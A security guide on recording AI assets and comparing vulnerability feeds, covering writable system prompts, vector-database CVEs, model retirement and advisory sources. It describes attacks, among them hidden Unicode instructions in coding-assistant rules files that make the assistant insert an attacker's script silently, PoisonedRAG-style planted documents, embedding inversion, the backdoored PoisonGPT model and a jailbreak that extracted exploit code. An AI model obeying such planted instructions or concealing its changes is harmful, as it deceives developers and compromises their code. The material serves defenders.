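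CodeWall sells this kind of testing, and most of the evidence comes from its own account. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an outside commentary, finds the vulnerability credible but the claimed scope "not fully evidenced". The number of prompts at risk is also uncertain. CodeWall found 95 configurations of prompts and models, but lists them among its findings beyond the SQL flaw. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, counts "95 writable system prompts".

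Rai also calls the causes classic application-security failures, which seems right. Yet a list of staff allowed to edit the prompts would not have revealed the danger, because the program that saved searches could edit them too. A prompt's record has to cover database accounts as well as people. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can list the accounts with write access to a table called `prompts`:

`SELECT grantee, privilege_type FROM information_schema.table_privileges WHERE table_name = 'prompts' AND privilege_type IN ('INSERT', 'UPDATE', 'DELETE');`

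The result omits superusers and column-level rights, and it lists groups without their members. If the account that saves searches is listed, the administrator can remove its write access to prompts without affecting the search log.

### Fields for a prompt

| Field | What to enter | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A number that rises with every edit, and the date | Connecting a bad answer to the wording in use at the time |
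| Hash | SHA-256 of the text before the program fills in its placeholders | Detecting edits that bypassed approval |
| Owner | A team or role | Assigning someone to respond |
| Location | Database table and row, file path or supplier's dashboard | Finding and restoring the text |
| Write access | People, database accounts and programs | Judging whether a flaw elsewhere exposes the prompt |
| Tools and permissions | What the prompt assumes each tool can do, and what its credentials allow | Estimating the damage from an altered prompt or an injection |
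| Tested with | The exact model, adapter and precision | Knowing when to test again |

Whether a modified prompt leaves a log trail depends on the system. CodeWall warns that it leaves none, but a database can log every write if the administrator turns this on. The application can also compute the prompt's hash whenever it loads the prompt and raise an alarm if the result differs from the approved value. The approved value has to be stored where accounts that can edit the prompt can't change it, or an attacker could replace both.

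The tools field needs two entries, one for what the prompt tells the model to do and one for what the tool permits, because a prompt doesn't set permissions. If the refund tool accepts any amount, the €50 limit depends on the model following the prompt, and a successful prompt injection could override it. Recording both entries shows the mismatch, so the company can set the limit in the tool itself.

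### Instructions hidden in project files

Coding assistants read standing instructions from project files, such as `AGENTS.md` or the rules files of the code editor Cursor. In *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (2025), the company Pillar Security hid instructions in a rules file using Unicode characters that most editors do not display. The visible text asked for good practice in writing web pages, while the hidden text told the assistant to add a script from an attacker's site and not mention it. The assistant complied. Both suppliers replied that users were responsible for reviewing what they accept. GitHub later added a warning to its website for files that contain hidden text.

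Git already records the version, hash and author of every edit to a prompt file, so most of the record needs no manual entry. But a reviewer can approve an edit without seeing invisible characters in it, and in an open-source project that edit can come from a stranger. The record should therefore include the date of the last scan for invisible characters, which cdxgen's audit rules can perform.

### Vector databases have ordinary CVEs

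The usual vulnerability management cycle works for the database software under a vector store, provided that the inventory records more than the software's name and version. For example, in Chroma, a popular open-source vector database, a client that creates a collection tells the server which embedding model to use to turn text into vectors. The server then downloads that model from Hugging Face. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) showed that Chroma's Python server loads the model before it checks the client's login. An attacker can therefore name their own model and switch on the option that runs scripts from its repository, and the server will run the attacker's code before it rejects the request.

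The flaw is CVE-2026-45829. Of the Chroma servers that Tonglet found exposed on the internet, 73 per cent ran version 1.0.0 or later, the range in which the feature exists. The vulnerable share is probably lower, because Chroma's Rust server, which its Docker Hub images have used since 1.0.0, is unaffected. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026) lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 as affected. At the end of June, more than four months after Tonglet first contacted Chroma, it listed no fixed version. A team that records only "Chroma 1.5.9" in its inventory cannot tell whether it is at risk, because the risk also depends on which server it runs and who can reach that server.

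OSV's *CVE-2026-45833* describes a similar Chroma flaw that lets any logged-in user with permission to update a collection run code. The risk depends on a company's access rules, and is much lower if only one import program has this permission than if every analyst does.

The record needs to list each open port and the networks that can reach it, because "authentication: on" is too vague. Milvus, another vector database, opened a management port, 9091, by default, according to OSV's *GHSA-7ppg-37fh-vcr6* (2026). Anyone could use it to read and change data or create user accounts without logging in, even when the administrator had turned on authentication for the main ports.

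Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10, released by February 2026, fixed the flaw. Teams that had moved to 2.5.21 or 2.6.5 in November 2025 to fix the login bypass described in *CVE-2025-64513* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, had to upgrade again. Version 2.4.24 also fixed the November flaw, but the February advisory lists no fix for the 2.4 series.

Who runs the database also matters. *Weaviate-security-release-November-2025* (Andreou, 2025) announced patches for two flaws in the Weaviate database. The supplier had already patched its cloud customers, but companies running their own copies had to upgrade. One flaw let someone who could add entries craft an entry name that made restoring a backup write files outside the intended folder. OSV's *CVE-2025-67818* (2025) describes versions before 1.33.4 as affected, but Andreou also lists patches for the 1.30, 1.31 and 1.32 series. A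 tool that relied on the description alone would flag a patched 1.32 server as vulnerable.

### How few planted documents an attacker needs

Documents in a vector store have no CVEs, and an attacker who can add a few of them may not need a software flaw to change the system's answers. Zou, Geng and colleagues tested such an attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). They selected questions with short factual answers, chose a wrong answer for each, and had a language model write passages supporting it. They put the question at the start of each passage so that the search would find it. Then they added five passages per question to a collection of about 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia. The system fetched the five nearest passages for each question, and Google's PaLM 2 model gave the attacker's answer 97 per cent of the time.

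The size of the collection gave almost no protection because the search selects passages by their similarity to the question. But the test favoured the attacker, who knew the questions in advance and could fill all five places, so the model received no passages that contradicted the false ones. PaLM 2 is also long out of date, and a newer model might well detect a false claim about world history. But its training would not have covered how to reset the appliance company's latest oven.

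The ingestion path, the route by which documents enter the store, is therefore the most important thing to record about the contents. The company's store includes old support tickets written by customers. If a nightly job imports every closed ticket, anyone who can email the support desk can add text to the assistant's input, even though they wouldn't be on a list of staff with write access.

For a vector store, a manifest of the documents is more useful than a single hash of the whole store, which would change every day. The manifest has a line for each document with its source, hash, import date, import batch and approver. At 300 bytes a line, a manifest for 40,000 documents takes 12 megabytes. If a planted document turns up, the team can use the manifest to find everything else that came in by the same route. It also gives the team a list of trusted sources in case it needs to rebuild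 the store.

### Recovering text from vectors

Vectors can reveal the text they were made from, though some teams treat them as anonymous because they look like meaningless lists of numbers. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained one model to guess a text from its vector and a second to revise the guess many times. Before each revision, they turned the current guess into a vector with the same embedding model that had produced the original, then compared the two vectors. They recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages (roughly 25 words) exactly, and also recovered full names from vectors of clinical notes. Exact recovery was much rarer for longer passages, and many stores use passages of several hundred words.

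A typical vector store keeps the original text next to each vector, so an attacker who breaks in doesn't need inversion to read it. CodeWall reports finding 3.68 million passages from Lilli's knowledge base in readable form. Inversion matters more when vectors are sent elsewhere without their text, for instance to an outside search service. The record should list every copy of the vectors, and those copies need the same access rules as the documents.

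Documents often lose their access rules when imported into a vector store. The assistant may then be able to fetch passages for any user from a file that only the finance team could open, unless the application filters results by user. The record should state which filter applies and where.

The embedding model needs its own inventory entry with an exact commit, like any other model. Knowing the version helps a team judge the risk of inversion, because the attack by Morris and colleagues relies on running the same embedding model. The version also matters in ordinary operation, because vectors from different embedding models are not comparable. If a team changes the model and recomputes only half the store, searches will miss relevant documents, perhaps including the current safety notice for an appliance, without raising an error.

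### Hosted models that change or disappear

For a hosted model, the record should contain the provider, the platform, the exact model name the program sends, the retirement date, a fallback and the channel where the provider announces changes. Some model names identify a fixed version, or snapshot, while others are aliases that the provider can point to a newer version.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 the same 50 programming problems. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, so the code itself was not necessarily worse. But a program that passed the answers straight to an interpreter would have failed, and customers who used the alias `gpt-4` moved to the June version without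 changing anything themselves.

Retirement is easier to plan for because Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, according to its *Model deprecations*. On 23 November 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own interface, but Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own dates, so where to look for notices depends on where the customer buys access. Some listed dates are only the earliest possible ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was listed to retire "not sooner than" 15 October and was still active in early December.

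Switching to a replacement model can also break the program that calls it. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any non-default value for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A company that had set temperature to zero to make its tests more repeatable would get errors after the switch. The record should therefore include the settings the program sends.

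Notice periods did not help customers when Anthropic cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them. Both ran on the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable 5 for general use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an export-control order at 5.21 p.m. Eastern Time that day barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone that evening.

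The cause was a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's tests found that weaker models could do the same. Jailbreaks seldom get a CVE, so a CVE feed would probably have given customers no warning. Anthropic apologised for the disruption in a post on X, quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), but few organisations would have listed X as a source of operational notices.

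Buying the same model from a reseller did not protect customers. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's older models kept working but were not always good substitutes. A writer at ServeTheHome described a development workflow that stopped because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at the work.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. The service kept its name, but Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and acknowledged that it would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. A customer that recorded only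 "Fable 5" could therefore receive answers from a model it had never tested. Applications should log which model answered, wherever the provider supplies this.

A fallback has to be a different model, and the team has to test it with the same prompt in advance. An older model from the same provider would have been enough in June, but not if the provider had suspended the customer's account. A model that the company runs on its own servers is the hardest for anyone else to switch off, though it may give worse answers. Data terms can also differ, so a company that sends customers' questions to a hosted model should check them before switching. Anthropic, for example, required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5.

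### Records for the support assistant

The records below are for the appliance company on 1 December 2026. The company's details are invented, but the Anthropic model names and dates are real. The records are in plain YAML because it is easier to read than CycloneDX. In CycloneDX, the prompt and the store's contents could be `data` components, and the hosted model could go under `services`.

```yaml
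system-prompt:
  id: prompt-support-main
  version: 47
  approved: 2026-11-18
  sha256: e4a17c09d25b86f3710ce94ab82d56f01f93ae67c40b8d25796ef10a3bd4c852
  owner: customer support team
  stored-in: PostgreSQL, table prompts, row 3
  write-access:
    people: two support managers, through the dashboard
    database-accounts: [dashboard_app, db_admin]
  tools:
    - name: issue_refund
      prompt-assumes: up to 50 euros
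      credentials-allow: up to 50 euros
    - name: get_order
      prompt-assumes: the current customer's orders
      credentials-allow: every customer's orders
  tested-with:
    - example-lab/base-8b, commit 4f1c9a7e, with each adapter
    - claude-opus-4-5-20251101
  not-tested-with: 4-bit copy on the smaller server

vector-store:
  id: store-support-documents
  software: PostgreSQL and pgvector, exact versions in the SBOM
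  run-by: appliance company
  owner: support documentation team
  contents: 40,000 documents, as text and vectors
  manifest: source, hash, date, batch and approver for each document
  ingestion:
    manuals-and-policies: staff upload, a second person approves
    closed-tickets: nightly import, no approval
  embedding-model: example-lab/embed-small
  embedding-commit: 91d3c7a05e2fb864d10a7c39e5f28b46ac03d917
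  database-accounts:
    read: [assistant_app, db_admin]
    write: [import_job, db_admin]
  search-filter: tickets only for the customer who wrote them
  network: port 5432, reachable from the company's application servers
  copies-of-vectors: nightly backup, same access rules

hosted-model:
  id: hosted-hard-questions
  provider: Anthropic
  platform: Claude API, called directly
  model: claude-opus-4-5-20251101
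  settings: temperature 0
  owner: machine-learning team
  retirement: 2027-01-22
  replacement: claude-opus-5-5, not yet tested, rejects temperature 0
  fallback: base model on the main server, then a human agent
  fallback-last-tested: 2026-10-05
  notices: deprecation page weekly, provider's news page daily, shared mailbox
  data-sent: customer's question and retrieved passages
```

The company can act on several of these entries before any advisory arrives. The order tool can read every customer's orders, so only the prompt stops the assistant from showing one customer's purchases to another. Customers can add text to the vector store through the nightly ticket import. The search filter should return a planted ticket only to the customer who wrote it, but a mistake in the filter would expose every customer to it. The hosted model will be retired in 52 days, and its replacement will reject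 the program's current settings.

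## How advisory feeds for AI compare with those for software libraries

The appliance company now has a record for each AI asset, with commits, hashes and owners. Those records only help if somebody publishes notices that identify those assets in the same way. Several free feeds do this well for the Python packages under the assistant, but the company has to piece together notices about the model, adapters, prompt and documents from sources that mostly serve other purposes.

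### The software feeds

Most other advisory feeds build on the CVE list. By April 2026 it held about 327,000 records, and 502 organisations could add to it, according to Infosecurity Magazine. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reported over 67,000 new records by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, but the year's total had already passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). If both counts were made on the same basis, more than 500 records a day appeared between those dates, about four times the 2025 average of 132. Nobody can read that many, so a record's usefulness depends on whether software can match it to an inventory.

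A CVE record without a machine-readable software identifier still names the product in words, which a person can match but a scanner usually can't. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on purls for commercial software, as saying that a "huge and growing percentage" of new CVE records have no such identifier. Alrich gave no figure, but was criticising a CISA white paper on data quality for ignoring the problem.

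The NVD copies CVE records within about an hour and adds details to some of them. The KEV catalog is far smaller and includes only flaws with a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, so it excludes a flaw without a CVE even if many attackers use it.

OSV, GitHub and GitLab organise their advisories by package. When Google (2021) announced the format that OSV uses, it explained that CPE names made it difficult to match a CVE automatically to a package and its versions. The OSV website now combines databases that publish in this format, and OpenSSF's *OSV Schema* lists eighteen exporters, including GitHub, the Python and Rust communities and several Linux distributions. GitHub's staff review package advisories before GitHub alerts the projects that use those packages. GitLab maintains its own database for its scanner and has published the free edition with a 30-day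 delay.

These databases cover AI libraries about as well as any others. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Transformers package* lists three entries for 2026, all concerning code execution, on the library that loads most Hugging Face models. It lists twelve for 2025, eleven of which describe text patterns that can tie up the processor. A team that runs Transformers can therefore learn about flaws in its loader the same way it learned about Starlette's. However, the entries don't identify any models that exploit the library.

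### How a tool reads an OSV entry

Reduced to the parts a scanner needs, an OSV entry for the Starlette flaw looks like this:

```json
{
  "id": "PYSEC-2026-161",
  "aliases": ["CVE-2026-48710"],
  "affected": [{
    "package": { "ecosystem": "PyPI", "name": "starlette" },
    "ranges": [{
      "type": "ECOSYSTEM",
      "events": [{ "introduced": "0.8.3" }, { "fixed": "1.0.1" }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

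The ecosystem is the package index or distribution that the name belongs to, here Python's public index. It identifies which "starlette" the entry covers and determines how to order the version numbers. Version 0.46.1 is later than 0.8.3, but a tool that compared them as text would put it earlier, because 4 comes before 8, and would miss the match. A tool that uses the ecosystem finds the package by name, checks whether the installed version lies between the two events, and reports 1.0.1 as the version to install. The aliases let it merge this entry with the CVE record.

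OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* shows how to query the database with a package version or commit hash, and how to check a whole SBOM with OSV's scanner. Neither method requires a person to interpret an advisory's description.

### No ecosystem for model hubs

The German adapter has a name, a commit and a purl, but no permitted value for the ecosystem field fits it. The list of permitted ecosystems, as a Rust library on docs.rs reproduced it in April 2026, has 48 values. They include Python and JavaScript packages, R packages for biologists, extensions for the code editor VSCode and hardened Docker images, but not Hugging Face or any other model hub.

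One of the 48 values, `GIT`, is a partial workaround. A Hugging Face repository is a Git repository, so an OSV entry could in principle identify a model by its repository and a range of commits. The company could query OSV today with the commit of every model it runs. The replies would almost certainly be empty, but it would be a mistake to log them as "no known vulnerabilities", because an empty reply would mean only that nobody had published an entry.

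Commit ranges also follow the history of only one repository, a limit that matters more for models than for libraries. The volunteer's quantised copy is in a different repository with its own history, so an entry for the base model's commits would not match it. A useful model advisory would need a way to cover everything derived from the affected model, or the company would have to look up each ancestor separately.

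Software already has a feed that could serve as a precedent for backdoored models. OpenSSF's list of exporters includes a repository of malicious packages, which are built to do harm. Few of these would qualify for a CVE, but scanners can match them by name and version, as they do packages with flaws. A backdoored model is more like a malicious package than a library with a bug. If a hub were added to the ecosystem list, the same arrangement could cover the quantised copy. Somebody would still have to find the backdoored models and write the entries, which is probably harder than adding the hub.

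Searching vulnerability records for model names can also give misleading results. GCVE, a decentralised numbering scheme that runs alongside CVE, has an optional `models` field, with `huggingface` as one of its permitted sources. GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026) defines the field as a list of the AI models that helped to write or analyse the record. A script that searched this field for Hugging Face models would wrongly report those models as affected products.

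### The NVD after 15 April 2026

Until April 2026 the NVD aimed to analyse every CVE. It had been falling behind since early 2024, and NIST (2026) gave up the aim on 15 April. Its analysts now give priority to three classes of flaw, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists:

- flaws in the KEV catalog
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
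- flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it

Other CVEs still appear in the NVD, with a label showing that nobody is scheduled to add details. Backlogged records that the NVD published before 1 March 2026 are now treated the same way. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to analyse a particular record, which it will do "as resources allow".

The decision is easy to understand from NIST's figures. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, while the CVE Program published about 48,000. If they processed the same number in 2026, they would cover roughly two in five of the records published by mid-November.

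The executive order's definition of critical software concentrates on software that runs with high privileges or controls access, such as operating systems, web browsers and identity systems, so a small library for loading quantised models hardly fits. Federal agencies surely use PyTorch, so its flaws may qualify under the second class, but a company outside government can't easily tell whether a less well-known loader or vector database qualifies. The KEV class covers a flaw only once attackers have started exploiting it. Starlette's flaw became a KEV entry in September, more than three months after the advisory.

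A scanner that relies on the NVD's CPE names finds no match for an unanalysed record, so the affected library looks the same as one without known flaws. Some CNAs supply CPE names or version ranges themselves, which reduces the problem. The backlog of unanalysed records goes back to early 2024 and covers two years in which companies were adopting AI libraries quickly. Before installing an older version of such a library, a team should check it in OSV or GitHub's database, which match by package name.

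The NVD has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one, so a supplier's rating of its own product will often be the only one in the record. This matters for libraries because two raters can reasonably disagree, as they did over Starlette.

NIST regards the April rules as a way to stabilise the database while it builds a more automated system. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August the agency asked the public 30 questions about how to do this, with a deadline of 13 October. Until the new system exists, teams should treat the NVD as one of several sources of detail and should not assume that a component is safe because the NVD has no match for it.

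### Flaws found by AI are not flaws in AI

Much of the pressure on these feeds comes from AI systems that search ordinary software for vulnerabilities. Epoch AI (2026) found that the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit flaws on its own. According to Anthropic's running count (2026), it had reported 5,087 of its models' findings to maintainers by 2 November. Maintainers had patched 629 of them, and the findings had led to 733 CVE or GitHub identifiers. Many more advisories are therefore likely.

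In all of these cases, AI was used to find the flaw, but the affected product may be a web browser or an image library with no AI in it. News reports often use "AI vulnerabilities" to mean both flaws found with AI and flaws in AI systems. A team that searches CVE records for the names of AI companies will increasingly find flaws those companies discovered in other people's software.

The CVE Program held a forum on the subject on 30 July 2026, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. According to the CVE Program's published notes (2026), some participants described tenfold increases in reports, with many duplicates and false positives. Good writing was no longer a sign that a report was valid, since AI tools made wrong findings look professional too. The biggest bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking them. The tenfold figure may not be typical, because the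 organisers treated their survey as a trial run and people receiving too many reports had more reason than most to attend.

Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security objected at the forum to talk of an apocalypse. Gamblin argued that CVE is a naming scheme and that a longer list of names partly reflects better reporting. Only a small fraction of the flaws needs urgent action. This is a good reason not to panic or judge risk by the number of CVEs, but it is less useful to a team that has to find the urgent flaws, because that depends on records a machine can match.

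Matching fails further down the supply chain, according to Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat, because a product may contain many upstream components under inconsistent names and with incomplete identifiers. Somebody then has to work out by hand whether a flaw in one of them affects the product. AI serving images, for example, combine vLLM, PyTorch, a web framework and dozens of smaller packages in one download. Olandt suggested putting the upstream purls in the SBOM and querying advisories by purl directly. The appliance company can do this for every Python package it runs. It can't yet do this for its models because there are no advisories to query, even though the models have purls.

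Another speaker, Daniel Larson of CISA, pointed out that AI tools find flaws in abandoned projects and in dependencies for which no CNA is clearly responsible. These gaps may delay identifiers for AI libraries more than for established web software, because a lot of AI code began as research and lost its maintainer once the paper was published.

The CVE Program's pilot for frontier AI companies responds to this flood. It runs for six months, followed by a review. Participating companies need reproducible evidence and human validation for each finding, must identify the product by its repository or download, and should give ranges of released versions where they can. If the supplier is not a CNA, the AI company can publish a record after 72 hours unless another CNA already has. If companies follow these terms, the records for ordinary packages, including AI libraries, could be better than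 average. The pilot won't fill the gap for weights or prompts, because it covers how companies report what their models find.

Anthropic also became a CNA on 28 July, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). Flaws in an AI company's model will not necessarily get CVEs just because the company is a CNA, as OpenAI's policy, discussed below, shows.

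### Sources that concern AI itself

The AI Vulnerability Database, AVID, is the closest thing to a CVE list for models. A non-profit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, runs it. AVID distinguishes a report, which is one observation of a problem, from a vulnerability, which its editors have reviewed and numbered. It covers bias and poor performance as well as security. Entries are in JSON and list the developer, the deployer and the affected model or dataset. The format has no equivalent of OSV's "introduced" and "fixed" events, so the company can learn from an entry that a model of this name has a problem, but not whether commit `4f1c9a7e` has it. In its first two years AVID numbered only a few dozen vulnerabilities, far too few for a missing entry to be evidence that a model has no problems.

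MITRE, which runs the CVE Program's daily operations, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Each technique has an identifier, and the catalogue also includes general mitigations and case studies of real attacks and research demonstrations. MITRE publishes the data in machine-readable form and updates it periodically. ATLAS describes how attacks work, which helps in deciding what to test. It is much less useful as an alert, because a technique such as prompt injection applies to nearly every language model. In October 2024 MITRE added an incident-sharing scheme. Organisations submit reports, and trusted members receive anonymised versions. Anonymity encourages companies to report, but it can also remove the product name, which members would need to check whether they use the affected product.

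The AI Incident Database, maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, records harms involving AI. Editors group press reports and other accounts into numbered incidents. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025, and anyone can download the data. Most entries concern deepfakes, accidents or unfair decisions and involve no technical flaw that an administrator could fix. A company might still search it before choosing a model, to see what has gone wrong in similar uses.

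Model hubs publish something closer to an advisory feed for individual files. Hugging Face shows scan results next to the files in a repository, from its own checks and from outside companies. One of these companies, Protect AI, had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in about 51,700 models. Each result applies to one exact file, a precision that AVID lacks. But the results mostly concern code that runs during loading, so a safetensors file with backdoored weights can pass. People who have already downloaded a file also won't learn that its verdict has changed unless they check again. Testing is needed to establish how reliable the verdicts are.

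Bug bounty platforms pay researchers for reports and sometimes publish them. Huntr is the main one for open-source AI software. Many of its reports become CVEs and then enter the package databases, so a team that already uses OSV will see most of the useful ones there. Huntr can still be worth checking for a library the team relies on heavily, because a published report often has more detail than the advisory. Bounties for hosted models tend to produce less public information. OpenAI, for example, asks researchers to keep a flaw confidential until it has been fixed or sufficiently mitigated.

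OpenAI's rules for its notices exclude much of what its customers might want to know. In its CVE policy, OpenAI (2025) says it will generally assign identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its servers. Jailbreaks and other problems with model behaviour go to separate channels. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE although customers had nothing to install. OpenAI would probably not assign one to a similar flaw in ChatGPT. A customer using both products would see Microsoft's in the CVE list more often and could wrongly conclude that it was less secure.

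The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). An ISAC is a membership body through which organisations exchange warnings about threats. In January 2026, Palo Alto Networks still described the centre as something to be set up. An AI-ISAC could help with flaws that have no patch, because members might share workarounds they would not publish. But small companies often don't join such bodies, and public scanners can't include confidential warnings.

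Other exchanges are planned. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a plan to bring AI developers and essential services together to share information on vulnerabilities. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the experts consulted thought the government's promises for its Gold Eagle coordination programme were overblown, though they saw some value in it for setting patching priorities. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has announced a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Before joining any of these, an organisation should ask whether the exchange will cover flaws in models or only flaws that models find in other software.

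### The feeds side by side

| Source | Identifier | Affected versions | Fix information | Severity | Machine-readable | Timeliness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list | CVE | Yes, but precision varies | Optional | Optional | JSON | Depends on the CNA | Software of all kinds, some hosted services, few models |
| NVD | CVE | CPE ranges, mainly for priority classes | Links | Usually the CNA's score | JSON | Record within about an hour, details later or never | Same as the CVE list |
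| KEV catalog | CVE | Product only | Required action and a deadline | None, but exploitation is known | JSON | After evidence of attacks | Exploited software, including LiteLLM and Starlette |
| OSV | Many, linked by aliases | Exact versions or commits | Fixed version | Usually CVSS | JSON | Soon after its source databases | Open-source packages, no model hubs |
| GitHub | GHSA and CVE | Package ranges | Fixed version | CVSS | JSON | Often the day of disclosure | Packages, including AI libraries |
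| GitLab | Usually CVE | Package ranges | Fixed version | CVSS | YAML | Free edition 30 days late | Packages, including AI libraries |
| AVID | AVID number | Model or dataset name, no range | Rare | Type of risk | JSON | Irregular | Models, datasets and AI systems |
| MITRE ATLAS | Technique or case number | None | General mitigations | None | YAML | Periodic releases | Ways of attacking AI |
| AI Incident Database | Incident number | None | None | Kind of harm, for some | Downloadable data | After press reports | Harm from AI in use |
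| Hub scan results | File and commit | One exact file | None | Safe, suspicious or unsafe | Through the hub | At upload and later rescans | Files on that hub |
| Bug bounty disclosures | Report number, often a CVE | Often | Often | Often CVSS | Varies | After a fix or a deadline | Mostly AI libraries and file formats |
| Providers' notices | Rarely a CVE | Model name or dates | What the provider changed | Rare | Mostly web pages and email | Provider's choice | That provider's products |
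| AI-ISAC | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Planned | AI threats, for members |

Only the package databases list both exact versions and a fix in a form that software can act on. Among the AI sources, the hub's scan results identify the exact asset but don't include a remedy, and the remedies in ATLAS aren't tied to specific assets. A team that wanted the equivalent of an OSV entry for a model would have to assemble it from several sources.

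### Eight flaws and where they appear

Eight well-known flaws make the comparison more concrete. Of these, only PoisonGPT has not been discussed already. In this 2023 demonstration, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to give a false answer about the first person on the moon, leaving the rest of its behaviour nearly unchanged. The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under an account name one letter away from the original publisher's.

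| Flaw | Asset | CVE list and NVD | OSV and GitHub package entries | Other places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass of PyTorch's restricted mode | Loader | CVE-2025-32434 | Yes | PyTorch's advisory |
| Chat template that runs commands in llama-cpp-python | Loader | CVE-2024-34359 | Yes | Maintainer's advisory |
| PoisonGPT | Weights | None known | None, no ecosystem for it | ATLAS case study |
| Invisible instructions in Copilot and Cursor rules files | Prompt | None known | None known | Pillar Security's post, ATLAS case study |
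| Code execution before login in Chroma | Vector store | CVE-2026-45829 | Yes, with no fix listed at the end of June | Researcher's post |
| Writing outside the backup folder in Weaviate | Vector store | CVE-2025-67818 | Yes, but the description omits patched older series | Supplier's post |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hosted service | CVE-2025-32711 | None, not a package | Microsoft's advisory |
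| Jailbreak behind the withdrawal of Fable 5 | Hosted service | None known | None, not a package | Anthropic's statements |

Five of the eight cases have a CVE, and four of those also have a package entry that a scanner can use. All four are flaws in conventional software, though two are triggered through a model file. The other three cases have no CVE, so the KEV catalog can't list them. AVID or the AI Incident Database might describe any of the eight, but a tool could not match that description to an inventory without a version range or a file hash.

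These are famous cases, so the proportions are surely more favorable than a random selection would give. PoisonGPT, for instance, got an ATLAS case study because it made a good demonstration. A volunteer's backdoored copy with 200 downloads would probably get at most a warning on its repository page, which the appliance company would see only if someone there visited the page.

Having an entry is also no guarantee that the scanner will show it.

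### ShadowRay, a CVE that scanners left out

Ray is an open-source program for spreading AI work, such as training a model, over many machines. It runs code that users send it, and by default it did not check who the sender was. In 2023 researchers reported this to Anyscale, the company behind Ray, along with four other flaws. Anyscale fixed the other four but disputed this one, arguing that Ray exists to run the code it receives and that the company instructs users, in Ray's documentation, to keep it inside a controlled network. The disputed flaw became CVE-2023-48022, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and a note that the supplier disagreed.

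Anyscale's position was reasonable, because Ray is designed to execute submitted code and a patch could do little for administrators who had opened its port to the internet. Many had done so, and in March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray servers for about seven months. The attackers used the processors to mine cryptocurrency and could also take passwords, access keys and models. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay because many victims' scanners had not warned them of the flaw.

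A scan can miss a record like this in several ways. Some tools hide disputed CVEs so that users don't see reports a supplier has rejected. Others have an option to show only flaws with a fix, such as `--ignore-unfixed` in Trivy and `--only-fixed` in Grype, and busy teams turn it on because they can't patch the rest. The CVE's description also named only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, so a tool that checked for exactly those would not have flagged 2.9.0, which behaved the same way.

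Each of these filters is reasonable for most software, but for AI infrastructure they exclude a fairly common type of flaw, in which the supplier considers open access a feature and the fix is to change the network. Anyscale responded to the attacks with a tool that checks whether a server's ports are open, and Ray gained optional login tokens in late 2025. By then, Oligo had found a second attack campaign and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet.

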